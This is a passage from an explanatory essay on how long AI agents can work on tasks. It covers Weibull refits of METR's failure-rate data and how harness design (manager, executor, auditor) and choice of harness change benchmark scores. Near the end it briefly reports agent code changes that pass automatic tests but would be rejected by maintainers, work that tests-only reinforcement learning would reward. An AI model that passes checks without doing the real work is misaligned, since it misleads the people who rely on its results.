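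Agents also take different kinds of wrong steps. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web framework, examined failed runs by coding agents. Only a quarter of Claude Fable 5's failed runs touched the files that needed fixing. The GPT-5.6 models found the right files in nearly 80% of their failed runs but fixed them incorrectly. Each model failed only a few times, so the difference may be chance. If it is real, the two families need different improvements, and an average loss wouldn't show which improvement each needs.

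### Testing the half-life against later data

Newer analyses don't support a constant failure rate. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to model how machines wear out. It adds one number, κ:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is Ord's formula. If κ is below 1, the failure rate falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the correction in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, puts the typical value for agents at about 0.6. For an agent with an 8-hour horizon, the change makes a large difference:

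| | Constant rate (κ = 1) | Falling rate (κ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Length completed 99% of the time | 7 minutes | 25 seconds |
| Length completed 80% of the time | 2.6 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Success on 16-hour tasks | 25% | 35% |
| Success on 24-hour tasks | 12.5% | 26% |

The agent does better than Ord first predicted on very long tasks but worse on short ones.

Claude Opus 4.6 is a good test of whether the failure rate is constant, because its horizon is much longer than those of the models Ord studied. Its 50% horizon is 12 hours, so a constant rate predicts an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, but METR's estimate was only a little over one hour. Much of the discrepancy comes from a few failures on very easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to just over 2 hours, much closer to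 the 2.9 hours a constant rate would then predict.

Hamilton reads the falling failure rate as good news because it suggests that agents don't accumulate errors and get worse as a task goes on. METR's data can't show this directly, because METR records whether each attempt passed or failed, not when it went wrong. The failure rate "over time" therefore comes from comparing different tasks.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 2 hours on half of the tasks and 64 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate is 49% at 8 hours and 42% at 16 hours. A constant failure rate that gave 49% at 8 hours would give 24% at 16 hours. The failure rate seems to fall because nearly all the long tasks that the agent completes are easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in his first essay.

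Stronger models had much lower failure rates in Hamilton's analysis, but their κ was no closer to the human value. METR's results are similar. A version of its curve with the same slope for all models predicted held-out tasks best, so better models seem to stretch the same curve over longer tasks. One would expect this if they made fewer errors, repaired more of them, or both.

None of these curves can establish how long a task an agent will complete 99% of the time. Hamilton's curve fits the data about as well as METR's, but Ord notes that its 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. Estimates for the longest tasks are uncertain too. METR's set has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to just over 7.

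### What the surrounding software adds

An agent can't repair an error it doesn't notice, and the harness can do more than a better predictor to help it notice. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to change the style of a document's headings using a word processor's own commands, but edited the underlying file directly instead. The agent stopped because the headings looked right, and it scored zero on the task.

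Their harness splits the work among three roles, usually played by copies of the same model:

- A manager keeps a written record of what the task requires and what is finished, and chooses the next small job.
- An executor does that job, starting with an empty context apart from the information it needs.
- An auditor inspects the result without being able to change it. The manager marks a requirement as complete only if the auditor's evidence supports it.

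With this harness, the same model followed the required procedure, the auditor checked all 15 headings, and the score rose to 0.89. The auditor is a copy of the model, but it can catch what the executor missed because it doesn't see the executor's reasoning, and Tsui found that models correct errors in other people's text much more readily than errors in their own.

The written record also helps with lost context, poor planning and repetition. In one task, a dialog box stopped responding, and the ordinary agent kept retrying it for more than 400 steps. The new harness recorded the failure and sent later executors to collect the missing evidence in other ways. In another task, the agent had to repair a spreadsheet and document it with screenshots before and after. The ordinary agent captured a first view of the errors but began the repair before taking all the "before" screenshots, and some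 errors remained in the file. The new harness's manager kept the missing screenshots on its list and scheduled them before the repair, and the score rose from 0.45 to 0.87.

Ma and colleagues tested the harness with Qwen 3.7-Plus, a model from Alibaba:

| Benchmark | Ordinary setup | LongHorizon-Harness |
|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (jobs that combine apps and commands) | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line jobs) | 69.7% | 77.2% |
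| OSWorld 2.0 (desktop jobs) | 2.8% | 8.3% |

On a 34-task subset of OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 12 tasks, up from 7. The OSWorld comparisons also changed how the agent controls the computer, so the record and the audit may not explain the whole gain. WeaveBench is a fairer test because both setups used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, to carry out the work.

Extra computation explains some of the improvement. On WeaveBench, the new harness used 2.3 times as many tokens, and Ma and colleagues don't report how the ordinary setup would do with as many. But on Terminal-Bench, the new harness used 24% fewer tokens and still solved more tasks, so extra computation can't be the only reason.

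More elaborate software doesn't always help. METR compared Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, with its own general-purpose harnesses and found no significant difference. One of METR's harnesses is a simple loop that lets the model act, shows it the result and repeats. When METR resampled its results many times, Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with this loop in 50.7% of the samples. GPT-5 did better with Codex than with METR's harness in 14.5%.

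The two findings are compatible. Ma and colleagues' ordinary setup already included Claude Code, and their gains came from adding a separate record and an independent check. METR's tasks also come mostly from software, where an agent can often find its errors by running the code. An auditor helps more when the agent's work looks finished but isn't.

Even running the code can miss many problems. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that when changes written by recent agents passed a benchmark's automatic tests, project maintainers would still have rejected about half of them. A harness that relied on those tests would have marked all of these changes as complete, and reinforcement learning that used only those tests as its score would have rewarded them.

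### How much belongs to the model

In their survey *The Horizon Gap*, Chen and colleagues write that the harness, not the model, is often what limits the length of task an agent can complete. They also list the division of credit between the two as one of the field's main unsolved measurement problems. Part of the difficulty is that the effect of a harness depends on the model inside it. The team behind *AgentCompass* (2026), a system for testing agents, ran the same models on the same programming problems with two harnesses:

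| Model | Solved with Mini-SWE-agent | Solved with OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 72% | 62% |

Switching to the OpenHands harness raised Gemini's score by 19 points, left Claude's unchanged and lowered DeepSeek's by 11. The effect of a harness therefore depends on the model, and a test with only one harness may rank two models in the wrong order.

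Software also can't supply an ability that the model lacks. Ma and colleagues saw smaller gains, and some losses, on short analytical tasks where the difficulty lay in a single step. An auditor can keep rejecting wrong proofs without bringing the model closer to a right one. Only a better model can fix failures like these, whether it improves through prediction or later training.

Better models also need fewer tokens to work with the new harness. On 17 game-related tasks, adding it more than tripled Qwen's token use, from 10.7 million to 34.3 million per task, because the weaker model needed many rounds of correction. Claude Opus 4.7's use fell from 16.5 million to 11.1 million. Yet Qwen with the new harness scored 0.73 on average, ahead of Opus with the ordinary one at 0.68. Changing the harness did not change Qwen's base model, so its prediction loss stayed the same.
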